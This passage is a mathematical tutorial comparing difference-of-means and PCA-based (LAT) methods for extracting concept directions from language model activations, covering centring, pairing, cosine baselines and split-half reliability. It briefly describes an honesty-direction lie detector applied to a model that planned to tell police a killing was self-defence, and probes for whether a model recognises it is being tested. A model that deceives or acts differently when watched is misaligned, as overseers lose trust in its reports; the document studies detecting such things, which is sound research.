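Zou and colleagues call their approach to the question-answering tests unsupervised because they extracted the direction without labels. They used labels only afterwards, to choose the layer and the sign.

This description fits random pairs of unlabelled texts. For functions, however, the researcher writes the instructions and so knows which activations belong to the honest condition. LAT uses this knowledge to pair each honest activation with a dishonest one. Alternating the order within pairs then removes the information about which activation was honest, but every pair still contains opposite conditions, which helps PCA. DoM uses the class labels and ignores the pairing.

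Lin and colleagues describe their method as "fully unsupervised", but they used their knowledge of which solutions were fast and which were slow to form the pairs, set the direction's sign and help choose layers. They took 4,000 pairs, subtracted slow from fast in half of them and fast from slow in the other half, and ran PCA on all the differences. They then chose the sign that gave the slow-to-fast differences a positive average score. They used another 2,000 pairs to check how well the direction at each layer separated the two kinds of difference, which helped them decide which layers to steer.

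Researchers disagree about which methods count as unsupervised. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) list both PCA and DoM under "unsupervised probes" in *Aggregate and conquer*, while Zou and colleagues count a difference between class means as supervised. When comparing two studies, checking which labels each one used, and at which step, is more useful than checking whether the method is described as unsupervised.

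The need for pairs also creates a problem when one class is much larger than the other. To use LAT on such datasets, Beaglehole and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller class until the numbers matched. With ten negative examples and one positive, for instance, they would use the positive example ten times to make ten pairs. Every difference would then contain the same positive activation, including anything peculiar to that text.

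### The LAT scan

A LAT scan is a map of scores by layer and token. To make one, a researcher runs the model on a new text, takes the activation at each layer and token, and computes its dot product with that layer's direction. The map shows where in the text the score rises and falls at each layer, and at what depth the signal appears for each token.

Zou and colleagues scanned the first 40 tokens of two replies from a chat model, Vicuna-33B-Uncensored. In the first scenario, the model had copied a friend's homework and had to say what it would tell the teacher. It admitted to the copying. In the second, it had killed someone and did not want to get caught, and it replied that it would tell the police it had acted in self-defence. Neither prompt included an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The scan of the second reply showed clearly more activity in the dishonest direction.

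This is some evidence that the direction represents more than the words of the original instructions. But the two replies differ in subject, and a reply about a killing might score differently from one about copied homework even if both were honest. A controlled test would need many more replies, including both honest and dishonest replies to the same question.

The researchers also turned the scan into a simple lie detector. For each token, they negated the honesty scores and summed them over the middle 20 layers, where reading worked best. They tried it on a story about a student who got a D− and threw out the teacher's gradebook. When asked what it would tell the teacher, the model gave the true grade and added that it might be tempting to lie and "say that I did better". The detector flagged those words even though the reply was honest. It seems to respond to the idea of lying as well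 as to lies, so a high score at one token does not show that the model is deceiving anyone.

### Two meanings of "LAT"

Because the name originally covered the whole procedure, any linear model can fill the third step, including a supervised one. When Zou and colleagues compared methods on utility, they described all five of the following as variants of LAT:

- **Prompt difference:** the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate".
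- **PCA:** the first principal component of unlabelled activations.
- **K-means:** an algorithm divides unlabelled activations into two clusters, and the direction runs from the centre of one to the centre of the other.
- **Mean difference:** the average of the high-utility activations minus the average of the low-utility ones, which is DoM.
- **Logistic regression:** the weights of a classifier trained on labelled activations.

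In this broad sense, DoM is one kind of LAT. Beaglehole and colleagues use LAT in the narrower sense, PCA on differences, when they compare it with linear and logistic regression.

The utility comparison applied "PCA" to the activations themselves, not to differences between them, so its results do not directly measure the usual form of LAT. The post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, from a project that Zou's co-author Dan Hendrycks mentored, avoids this ambiguity by reporting "PCA" and "PCA_diffs" separately.

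Zou and colleagues use "LAT scan" for both the map of scores and the process of extracting a direction. The name LAT does not appear in the repeng tutorial, where the result of PCA on differences is called a "control vector".

### Variants in use

Even within the narrow meaning, implementations apply PCA to different vectors. *repeng* (Vogel, 2024), a popular library for making steering vectors with little programming, takes some of its code from the repository of Zou and colleagues. By default, it subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in every pair, without reversing the order for any pair.

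Other steering software lets users choose from several extraction methods. EasySteer, a framework by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), supports both vectors computed from activations and vectors learned through training. One option for PCA in such software is to centre each pair separately. If c = (h⁺ + h⁻)/2 is the midpoint of a pair, then

h⁺ − c = d/2 and h⁻ − c = −d/2

so PCA receives every difference in both orders, at half its length. The table compares this option with the other versions.

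| Version | Vectors given to PCA | Choice of sign |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, concepts | Differences within random or opposite-class pairs | Labelled examples |
| Zou and colleagues, functions | h⁺ − h⁻, reversed in every second pair | Labelled examples |
| *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* | Differences within pairs, from standardised activations | Towards higher utility |
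| Beaglehole and colleagues | h⁺ − h⁻, multiplied at random by +1 or −1 | Arbitrary, which they say matters only for steering |
| Lin and colleagues | h⁺ − h⁻ for half the pairs, h⁻ − h⁺ for the rest | Positive average score for slow-to-fast differences |
| *repeng* | h⁺ − h⁻ for every pair | Towards the positive examples |
| Pair-centred PCA | h⁺ − c and h⁻ − c for every pair | Labelled examples |

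Reversing exactly half the pairs balances the two orders, and centring each pair makes the average of the inputs exactly zero. Random signs balance the orders only approximately. If every pair happens to receive the same sign, PCA subtracts the whole average difference, as in repeng's method. The chance of this is 1 in 16 with five pairs and negligible with 100.

Keeping every difference in the same order can fail on some datasets. *Two bugs in repeng*, by a user called bamdad, describes a natural design in which the positive prompt stays fixed and only the negative prompt varies. The vector then reflects variation among the negative prompts instead of the concept.

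The other bug that bamdad reports is that repeng can return different vectors when run twice on identical data. For vectors with more than about 500 dimensions, which includes the activations of most language models, its PCA routine automatically switches to a faster algorithm that uses random numbers, and repeng does not fix the random seed. The difference is too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90 (angles of roughly 59 to 26 degrees). Changing one setting makes the routine always use the exact algorithm, which removes the problem. Without that change, a low cosine similarity between a LAT vector and a DoM vector could partly result from the random algorithm rather than a real difference between the methods.

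## When do the two methods return the same direction?

The DoM and LAT directions are close when the average difference is large compared with the variation from pair to pair. Otherwise they can be far apart, even perpendicular. If the PCA routine is exact, any disagreement comes from the difference between the two formulas.

### The first and second moments

Take n pairs with difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ, each running from the negative example to the positive one. DoM is their average, also called their first moment:

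μ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

Their second moment is a matrix:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the average of (u · dᵢ)², which measures how far the differences dᵢ extend along u, regardless of sign.

To see how the two moments are related, write each difference as dᵢ = μ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the pair's deviation from the average. Multiplying out gives

dᵢdᵢᵀ = μμᵀ + μeᵢᵀ + eᵢμᵀ + eᵢeᵢᵀ

The deviations average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when we average over pairs. The last term becomes the covariance C. Therefore

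M = C + μμᵀ

PCA without centring returns the u that maximises

uᵀMu = uᵀCu + (u · μ)²

The first term is large for directions along which the pairs differ from one another, and the second is large for directions close to μ. If the second term dominates, the maximizing direction is close to μ. Henry uses this decomposition to describe DoM as a limiting case of LAT without centring.

Geometrically, each difference vector is a point. DoM finds the point with the smallest average squared distance to all of them. PCA finds the best-fitting line through the origin, or through their average if the vectors are centred first.

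### The condition for exact agreement

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. PCA without centring returns the leading eigenvector of M, which is the one with the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose μ is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue a. Then

Mμ = Cμ + μ(μᵀμ) = (a + ‖μ‖²)μ

so μ is also an eigenvector of M, with a larger eigenvalue. The other eigenvectors of C are perpendicular to μ, so adding μμᵀ leaves their eigenvalues unchanged. If b is the largest of those, LAT returns the direction of μ exactly when

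a + ‖μ‖² > b

If μ is not an eigenvector of C, it can't be an eigenvector of M either, and exact agreement is impossible.

In *Large Signal Libraries*, Nunes (2026) proved this condition for a finance problem, which asks when the plain average of a set of trading-signal vectors matches their first principal component. Nunes splits each vector into a part along the average and a part perpendicular to it. The two parts must be uncorrelated, and the mean squared length of the first must exceed the mean squared component of the second along any perpendicular direction. Honesty pairs would violate the first requirement if, for example, the pairs that differed most in honesty also tended to have the more formal text on the honest side.

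Suppose the first coordinate stands for honesty and the second for formality, and μ = (2, 0). On average, the two texts in a pair differ by 2 in honesty and not at all in formality, although individual pairs vary in both. The table shows the direction LAT returns without centring for three covariances.

| C | M | LAT direction | Cosine with DoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 3]] | [[5, 0], [0, 3]] | (1, 0) | 1 |
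| [[1, 0], [0, 6]] | [[5, 0], [0, 6]] | (0, 1) | 0 |
| [[1, 1], [1, 2]] | [[5, 1], [1, 2]] | (0.957, 0.290) | 0.957 |

In the first two rows, μ is an eigenvector of C with a = 1, so a + ‖μ‖² = 5. The directions match when the variance in formality is 3 and are perpendicular when it is 6. The result changes abruptly at 5, where all directions in the plane tie as the top principal component.

In the third row, honesty and formality are correlated across pairs, which tilts LAT's vector about 17 degrees towards formality. In two dimensions, the tilt θ satisfies

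tan 2θ = 2c / (M₁₁ − M₂₂)

where c is the covariance between the coordinates, and M₁₁ and M₂₂ are the diagonal entries of M. Here tan 2θ = 2/3. A small denominator makes the tilt very sensitive to correlation. With a variance in formality of 4.9, a covariance of only 0.1 would tilt the vector by 32 degrees.

### How large must the average difference be?

In practice, μ is never exactly an eigenvector of C, so a guarantee of approximate agreement is more useful. Let m be μ scaled to length 1, let v be the direction that LAT returns without centring, and let θ be the angle between them. Since v maximises uᵀMu, its value is at least as large as that of m:

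‖μ‖² cos²θ + vᵀCv ≥ ‖μ‖² + mᵀCm

Rearranging, and using the fact that vᵀCv cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of C, gives

sin²θ ≤ λ_max(C) / ‖μ‖²

If the largest variance of the differences in any direction is 1% of ‖μ‖², the cosine between the two directions is at least 0.995. At 10%, it is at least 0.949. Above 100%, the bound guarantees nothing, although the directions may still agree.

The bound depends on the largest variance in any single direction, not on the total variance. Suppose activations have 4,000 dimensions, the differences have a variance of 0.01 along each, and ‖μ‖² = 4. The total variance is 40, ten times ‖μ‖², and a typical difference vector has a cosine of only about 0.3 with μ. The exact condition still holds easily, because the variance in every direction perpendicular to μ is only 0.01. The two methods can therefore agree even when the difference vectors of individual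 pairs point in quite different directions from DoM's vector.

Nunes derives an even lower threshold for vectors of length 1 that scatter symmetrically around their average. In q dimensions, the average is the leading direction whenever the mean squared component along it exceeds 1/q, which is its share if the vectors point in random directions. This case is relevant to versions of LAT that scale every difference to length 1. (Scaling also changes the average, so the direction that LAT then matches may not be exactly DoM's.)

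Real activations are much less symmetric. Henry estimates that the contrast between paired texts effectively spreads over only 3 to 14 axes in some model families and 20 to 78 in Gemma 2. With so few axes, a single source of irrelevant variation can be comparable in size to μ.

### What centring removes

If every difference runs from negative to positive, the average that standard PCA subtracts is μ, so PCA works with

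M − μμᵀ = C

Centring therefore removes the term that moves LAT's direction towards DoM's. *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) gives exact results and bounds for the general case. When μ is an eigenvector, as Nunes notes, centring subtracts ‖μ‖² from its eigenvalue and leaves the others unchanged. The condition for agreement then becomes a > b, regardless of the length of μ.

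In the first row of the table, centring changes the cosine from 1 to 0. In the third row, it lowers the cosine from 0.957 to 0.526, which widens the angle from 17 to 58 degrees.

Centred PCA can still find the concept if the pairs vary more in the strength of the concept than in anything else. For example, it returns (1, 0) when the variance is 3 in honesty and 1 in formality. A dataset that mixes blatant lies with slight evasions might vary in this way. But the method would then be detecting the variation in strength, not the average difference.

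The failure that bamdad reports in *repeng* when the positive prompt stays fixed is an extreme case. If h⁺ is the activation for that prompt ("Tell me about oceans."), then

dᵢ − μ = (h⁺ − hᵢ⁻) − (h⁺ − m⁻) = m⁻ − hᵢ⁻

The positive activation cancels, so the result contains no information about oceans. bamdad found an absolute cosine of 1.000 at every layer between the vector and the first principal component of the negative activations alone. The cosine between vectors from two halves of the data was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for DoM.

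### Why reversing some differences helps

Reversing a difference changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, but (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ, so M stays the same. What changes is the average that centring subtracts. If sᵢ is +1 or −1 for each pair, that average is

r = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢdᵢ

and PCA works with M − rrᵀ. When exactly half the signs are negative, as in the alternating formula of Zou and colleagues, μ cancels out of r. Only a remnant of the pair-to-pair variation is left, and it shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

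Beaglehole and colleagues choose the signs at random. Averaged over all possible choices, rrᵀ equals M/n, because the cross terms between different pairs cancel. The matrix after centring is then, on average,

(1 − 1/n) M

which has the same eigenvectors as M. The average loss is 20% with 5 pairs and under 1% with 128. A particular draw can do worse. If four of five differences keep their order and one is reversed, μ enters r with a weight of 0.6, and centring removes 36% of μμᵀ.

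Including every difference in both orders makes r exactly zero. Compusense's *Investigating control-centred results after uncentred principal component analysis* (2025) describes this case for product tests that compare several test products with one control, where centred PCA on the differences in both orders is equivalent to uncentred PCA on the test-minus-control differences alone.

The next table gives the cosine between the DoM direction and the direction from each form of LAT, using the same three covariances. The entries for half-reversed and randomly signed differences hold for large numbers of pairs.

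| Input to PCA | Matrix | Formality variance 3 | Formality variance 6 | Correlated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, not centred | M | 1 | 0 | 0.957 |
| Same order, centred | C | 0 | 0 | 0.526 |
| Half reversed or random signs, centred | about M | about 1 | about 0 | about 0.957 |
| Both orders, centred | M | 1 | 0 | 0.957 |

Reversing the order prevents only the disagreement that centring causes. It does not help in the middle case, where irrelevant variation exceeds the average difference even without centring.

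The code that fits the direction may not show which form of LAT a study used. Floyed's version centres all the vectors it receives, so whether μμᵀ remains after centring depends on how earlier steps in the pipeline ordered the examples within each pair.

### Is LAT undefined in the ideal case?

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for DoM using a case with perfect data, where every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*. Every difference is then v\*, so DoM recovers it exactly. They conclude that PCA on the differences, a method they attribute to Zou and colleagues, has no first principal component in this case because the differences have no variance.

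This conclusion is correct if every difference is taken in the same order and PCA centres them, because the covariance C is then zero and no direction has more variance than any other. It is incorrect for the alternating formula that Zou and colleagues give for functions such as honesty. Half the inputs are then v\* and half are −v\*, so their average is zero and their covariance is v\*v\*ᵀ. All the variance lies along v\*, and PCA returns that direction exactly, with or without centring. If the signs are random, centred PCA fails only when every pair happens to receive the same sign.

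Real differences are never identical, but nearly identical differences are arguably worse for the centred, same-order form, because the first principal component then exists and is misleading. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026), a paper on robots that move jointed objects, analyses motions that all equal one common motion plus small deviations. PCA without centring recovers the common motion, while centring subtracts it and leaves mostly the deviations. Similarly, centred LAT on almost identical honesty differences would return a direction of leftover noise without any warning.

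Im and Li also note more generally that the direction of greatest variance need not be the direction from negative to positive examples. This applies to every form of LAT, as the case with a formality variance of 6 shows.

They also prove that μ is the best single vector to add to the negative activations, in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between each shifted activation and its positive partner:

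average of ‖hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ − v‖²

The proof requires only that the averages exist. With the best choice of length, a vector at an angle θ to μ reduces the squared distance by ‖μ‖² cos²θ. A vector whose cosine with μ is 0.957 therefore achieves 92% of DoM's reduction, and one whose cosine is 0.526 achieves only 28%.

The theorem is less decisive than it may seem, since minimising the average squared distance to a set of points is what an average does by definition. PCA without centring minimises a different distance, in which each pair has its own multiple of the direction:

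average of ‖dᵢ − (u · dᵢ)u‖²

Steering usually adds the same vector to every activation, so Im and Li's criterion fits it better. But moving an activation close to its positive partner does not guarantee the intended change in the model's output, because differences of equal length between activations can have very different effects on later layers.

### How pairing changes the result

How a researcher pairs the examples affects LAT, because the pairing changes C, but it doesn't affect DoM. Let δ be the difference between the two class means and W the within-class covariance averaged over the two classes (the Σ of linear discriminant analysis).

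If each pair contains one positive and one negative example, drawn independently, the average difference is δ. The variation in the two examples adds up, so C = 2W and

M = 2W + δδᵀ

Now suppose the pairs are random and the classes are equally common. Half of the pairs contain two examples of the same class. Their differences have an average of zero and contribute only 2W. The other half contain opposite classes, in one order or the other, and contribute 2W + δδᵀ. Overall,

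M = 2W + ½δδᵀ

This is twice the covariance of all the activations pooled. *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (2025) gives the pooled covariance for two balanced classes whose noise is equal in every direction as the average noise covariance plus ¼δδᵀ, since each class mean lies half of δ from the overall mean. The same reasoning works for any W. With enough data, random pairing therefore returns the same direction as PCA on the unpaired activations.

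Zou and colleagues report that PCA on differences gave better directions than the alternatives, and that pairing is most useful when the two texts are similar in everything except the concept. Based on the algebra, the advantage seems to come from this similarity. Random pairing also becomes weaker when the classes are unbalanced. If a share p of the examples is positive, the factor ½ becomes 2p(1 − p), which is only 0.18 when one example in ten is positive.

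Matching removes some of the noise. Suppose the variation within a class is the sum of two independent parts, W = S + R, where S comes from content that the two texts in a pair share, such as their topic, and R from everything else. The shared content cancels in the subtraction, leaving

M = 2R + δδᵀ

The shared content cancels completely only if it contributes the same vector to both activations. If the contrast between honest and dishonest texts is stronger for some topics than for others, part of the topic's effect remains in C.

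For example, let δ = (2, 0), and let the within-class variance be 0.5 for honesty and 2 for formality. Matching removes 1.5 of the variance in formality.

| Pairing | M | LAT direction |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, opposite classes | [[5, 0], [0, 1]] | honesty |
| Independent, opposite classes | [[5, 0], [0, 4]] | honesty |
| Random, balanced classes | [[3, 0], [0, 4]] | formality |

DoM returns (2, 0) in all three cases. LAT finds the honesty direction by a wide margin with matched pairs and by a narrow margin with independent opposite-class pairs, but misses it with random pairs. In this example, ‖δ‖² must exceed 3 for LAT to succeed with independent opposite-class pairs, and 6 with random pairs.

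A stronger contrast helps for the same reason. Doubling the average difference in honesty multiplies ‖μ‖² by four. This may be why Zou and colleagues got better directions for power by pairing scenarios that differed greatly in power, although the wider contrast may have helped in other ways too.

### Why more data does not remove the gap

Collecting more pairs of the same kind makes the estimates of μ and M more precise, so DoM converges to the true average difference and LAT to the leading eigenvector of the true M. If these directions differ, more data will not make the two methods agree. In the correlated example, the cosine without centring approaches 0.957 rather than 1 as the number of pairs grows.

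More data can lower the cosine between the two directions. With a single pair, M = ddᵀ, so LAT without centring returns the same direction as DoM. The two methods disagree only once there are enough pairs to show how the differences vary.

Nunes reaches the same conclusion about financial signals. The paper began with a report that the average of roughly 3,000 signals over 20 assets had a correlation of about 90% with a leading principal component of returns. Nunes finds that the number of signals could not explain this correlation, because adding signals improves the estimates without forcing the average and the principal component to agree.

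Henry found a similar pattern in language models when comparing how accurately DoM and LAT without centring read 17 concepts in six models. The gap in AUROC between the methods did not shrink as the number of training pairs rose from 10 to 200. Random error would shrink with more pairs, so Henry interprets the gap as a sign of bias, meaning that LAT converges to a different direction.

Extra pairs may also contain less new information than their number suggests. If the deviations of any two vectors from their average have a correlation of ρ, Nunes calculates that n of them are worth only

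n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand vectors are worth about ten. Pairs built from one template, or cut from the same few sentences, could easily share this much. Adding more of them would make neither vector much more accurate, and the gap between the vectors would remain. To narrow it, a researcher has to change what goes into M, by matching the texts more closely or by choosing pairs with a stronger contrast in the concept.

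## How is agreement between the two directions measured?

The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the DoM vector and the LAT vector. A value such as 0.7 is hard to interpret by itself, because the two methods may have found different directions, or the same direction estimated imprecisely from too few texts. To tell which, a researcher needs to know the cosine expected between two unrelated vectors and, for each method, the cosine between vectors computed from different sets of texts.

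### The procedure

1. Record activations at one layer and one token position for one set of texts, and give the same activations to both methods.
2. Compute the DoM vector μ and the LAT vector v, and divide each by its length.
3. Use the labels to choose the sign of v, so that positive examples score higher on average than negative ones.
4. Take the dot product of the two unit vectors.

In the two-pair honesty example, DoM gave (4, 4), and LAT with differences scaled to length 1 gave (0.75, 0.66) after the sign check. Scaling the DoM vector to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). The cosine similarity between the DoM and LAT directions is about 0.997, an angle of roughly 4 degrees.

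The first step is to exclude differences that don't come from the two formulas. For example, the direction for a concept can change a great deal with depth. Henry compared DoM vectors at the first and last layers of the region where a concept takes shape and found an average absolute cosine of only 0.285. A DoM vector from one layer and a LAT vector from another could therefore disagree just because they come from different layers.

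### Signs and absolute values

Many studies report the absolute value of the cosine. This is valid for DoM and LAT on the same texts because the third step already makes the cosine positive. Positive examples score higher on average exactly when v · m⁺ > v · m⁻, which is the same as v · μ > 0.

The two directions can have opposite signs if the researcher sets the sign differently. Floyed's code sets it by a vote among groups of examples. If a few pairs have very large differences one way and most have small differences the other way, the vote can go against the average, and the cosine will be negative. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would hide that conflict.

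Taking the absolute value of the cosine loses more information when labels have fixed the sign of each vector independently, as with two DoM vectors from different datasets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on statements that followed the dishonest-person instruction from the honesty experiment of Zou and colleagues. They labeled true statements as lies in this dataset because the user expected false ones. On ordinary true and false statements, the classifier had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it usually ranked them in the wrong order. Taking the absolute cosine would make such a reversal look like agreement.

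Taking absolute values before averaging also makes noise look like weak agreement, because the absolute cosines between unrelated vectors have a positive average. Their signed cosines would average to zero over many repetitions.

### The chance level

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its average absolute value is about

√(2/(πd))

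For d = 4,096, a common size for models with around 8 billion parameters, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is 0.012. About 95% of random cosines lie between −0.031 and 0.031, so even a cosine of 0.1 is far larger than two random directions would produce.

However, activations vary more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues found that the variation in their 8,192-dimensional activations was equivalent to an even spread over fewer than 100 dimensions. Random directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Different concepts also tend to have related directions. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed DoM vectors for 1,036 contrasts, such as warmth and coldness, from stories written by a language model. In Qwen3-8B, the median cosine between the warmth vector and the others was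 0.163, or 13 times the chance level.

DoM and LAT also start from the same difference vectors, so the cosine expected between two random vectors is too low a baseline for chance agreement. Suppose the differences are pure noise, equally large in every direction. Both methods return linear combinations of these differences, so their chance agreement depends more on the number of pairs than on the 4,096 dimensions of the space. The average absolute cosine between DoM and LAT without centring would be about 0.09 with 100 pairs and about 0.27 with 10 pairs.

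A better baseline comes from swapping the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs, recomputing DoM, and repeating this many times. Without centring, LAT's vector stays the same up to sign, because M does not depend on the order within pairs. The resulting cosines show how well DoM would match LAT if the labels were arbitrary but the activations were just as unevenly spread. Even a cosine far above this baseline doesn't show that the shared direction represents the intended concept, since both methods can pick up the same flaw in the texts.

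### Split-half reliability

The other reference point is how closely a method agrees with itself on different data. The researcher randomly splits the pairs into two halves, runs the method on each, and takes the cosine between the two resulting directions. The average cosine over many such splits is the method's split-half reliability. If DoM's reliability is only 0.75, a cosine of 0.75 between DoM and LAT on separate halves is not evidence that they estimate different underlying directions.

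*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses both kinds of reference point to assess a direction that represents the average preferences of a chatbot's users. Refitting the direction on different splits of the data gave a cosine of 0.865. This was higher than the level for 200 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but lower than the cosine between refits that used the same split with different random seeds.

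All the pairs from one topic or sentence should go into the same half. If two pairs about the same topic are split between the halves, any peculiarity of the topic will appear in both vectors and raise their cosine similarity. The same applies to pairs cut from one sentence at different points, as in the repeng tutorial.

Comparing a direction with one computed from a larger set of pairs also overstates agreement if the larger set includes the original pairs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, DoM vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs for most datasets. But the 100 pairs were among the 500, so the two vectors shared part of their error. Under the model in the next subsection, a cosine of 0.9 in this design corresponds to a split-half reliability of about 0.76 with 100 pairs in each half.

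### How many pairs does DoM need?

For DoM, the split-half reliability follows from the mean and covariance of the difference vectors. Suppose each half contains n pairs. The two estimates are

μ + ε₁ and μ + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent errors. Averaging n differences with covariance C leaves an error with covariance C/n, so the expected squared length of each error is tr(C)/n. The trace, tr(C), is the sum of the variances in all dimensions.

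The errors are independent of each other, so on average they add nothing to the dot product of the two estimates, which is ‖μ‖². They do add to the length of each estimate, whose expected square is ‖μ‖² + tr(C)/n. The cosine is therefore approximately

cos(n) ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(C)/n) = 1/(1 + c/n), where c = tr(C)/‖μ‖²

The constant c measures the pair-to-pair variation relative to the average difference. A reliability of 0.90 requires n = 9c pairs in each half, 0.95 requires 19c, and 0.99 requires 99c. The cosine between one estimate and the true direction is higher, about the square root of cos(n), because only one of the two vectors contains error. At a reliability of 0.95, this cosine is about 0.975.

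Because c depends on the total variance, DoM can be unreliable even when it would match LAT exactly with unlimited data. In the earlier example with 4,000 dimensions, the total variance was 40 and ‖μ‖² was 4, so c = 10. With 50 pairs in each half, the agreement between the two halves' DoM directions would be only 0.83.

The formula fits the results of Scherbakov and colleagues. When they drew the stories for each side of a contrast independently, two DoM vectors from 8 stories per side had a median cosine of 0.39–0.47, depending on the model. Solving for c gives about 9 to 12.5. With these values, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91–0.93 for 128 stories per side, the same range they measured.

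They also compared sets of matched story pairs, in which both stories share a setting and characters. The cosine was 0.988–0.990 with 250 pairs in each set and 0.994–0.995 with 500. Both results give a c of about 2.5 to 3, so matching cut the number of stories needed to roughly a quarter, even though DoM ignores which stories form a pair.

Some concepts need more data than others. Truthfulness versus lying and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. Vectors generally converged more slowly when the stories on the two sides used similar words. This fits the formula if similar wording shortens the average difference, since halving ‖μ‖ multiplies c by four.

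LAT has no equally simple formula, because its reliability also depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of its matrix. In the earlier honesty–formality example, suppose the variance is 1 in honesty and 4.9 in formality, and μ = (2, 0). DoM has c = 5.9/4, or about 1.5, and needs 28 pairs in each half to reach 0.95. LAT without centring has eigenvalues of 5 and 4.9. With the correct M it returns the honesty direction, but a small sampling error can turn its vector far towards formality. If the variation is normally distributed, LAT would need tens of thousands of pairs to reach 0.95. Each method therefore needs its own split-half test.

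### Gemma 2 and the 250-pair corpus

Henry's study of 17 concepts used 250 pairs per concept in every model. Henry split each set of pairs into halves of about 125 and computed a DoM vector from each half. The mean cosine between the two vectors was 0.966–0.975 in seven models from six families, but 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B.

To find out how many pairs the model would need, Henry fitted the formula 1/(1 + c/n) to a larger collection of pairs. The median c was about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for a GPT-2 control.

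| Model | c | Predicted cosine with 125 pairs per half | Measured cosine | Pairs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 0.72 | 0.760 | about 930 |
| GPT-2 control | 3.3 | 0.97 | about 0.97 (seven models) | about 63 |

The slowest concepts in Gemma-2-2B, including deception and authorisation, would need between 1,272 and 1,486 pairs. These numbers are extrapolations, and another fit gave a less favourable median c of about 81. Both fits give the same order of magnitude and the same slowest concepts.

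Gemma-2-2B does represent the concepts. Classifiers trained on half of the pairs separated the other half with an AUROC of 0.89–0.999, about as well as in GPT-2. But the differences between paired texts vary along many more axes in Gemma-2-2B, and averaging 125 differences leaves much of that variation in the result.

The error also affects experiments that use the estimated direction. After Henry projected the direction out of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a classifier still recovered the concept as well as before (0.948 before and 0.95 after). In GPT-2, the same operation lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. Without the split-half test, one might conclude that Gemma stores concepts in a fundamentally different way. Henry initially attributed Gemma's unusual results to its attention design, but withdrew that explanation after measuring the direction's reliability.

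### Reliability in three languages

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured how reproducible sentiment directions are in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with each pair containing a pleased message and an annoyed one about the same topic. They chose a layer using ten topics and measured split-half agreement on the other fifteen, keeping all pairs on a topic in the same half. They tested AfroLlama, a model for African languages, and three sizes of Gemma 4.

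| Language | Split-half cosine of DoM, last token |
|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 |

Said and colleagues repeated the comparison with different divisions of the topics, and the order of the languages was the same in all 77 comparisons they could complete. The models' tokenizers also split Yoruba words into more pieces than Hausa or English words, but Said and colleagues do not claim that this causes the difference. Languages differ in how much training text a model has seen, and in many other ways.

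In the smallest Gemma 4 model, with about 30 pairs in each half, the cosine was 0.852 for English and 0.101 for Yoruba. The formula then gives a c of roughly 5 for English and roughly 270 for Yoruba, so reaching a cosine of 0.95 in Yoruba would take around 5,000 pairs. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the Yoruba cosine runs from −0.10 to 0.30.

In the Yoruba case with a cosine of 0.101, logistic regression could still predict sentiment from the same layer with 62.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Scherbakov and colleagues also found that with only 8 stories per side, DoM's median AUROC was already 0.81–0.93, although two such vectors agreed poorly. Many directions can separate two classes fairly well, so good accuracy is not evidence that another sample would produce the same vector.

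Said and colleagues also compared DoM with logistic regression weights, using the same halves and layers. DoM had the higher split-half cosine in all 23 cases they could test, and in 17 of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. For English text in the smallest Gemma model, the cosines were 0.858 for DoM and 0.516 for the classifier weights.

The comparison somewhat favours DoM, because the researchers chose the layers where DoM was most reproducible. They also tried only one strength of the penalty on large weights. But a large gap is expected when there are far fewer examples than dimensions, because many boundaries then fit the training data. The study did not test LAT, so it does not rank DoM against LAT.

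### What a reliable direction can still get wrong

A high split-half cosine shows that repeating the procedure would give a similar vector, but that vector may still represent the wrong thing. In one of the Yoruba tests, AfroLlama's sentiment direction reached an agreement of 0.943 at layer 2. It also had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones, so it represented length rather than sentiment. Said and colleagues therefore excluded any layer where the absolute cosine between the sentiment and length directions was 0.15 or more.

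A split also tests only the choices that differ between the halves. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied DoM directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The positive and negative prompts contained the same tasks, but the positive ones announced an evaluation and the negative ones looked like ordinary use. Noël wrote six positive and six negative wordings and paired them to make 36 contrasts.

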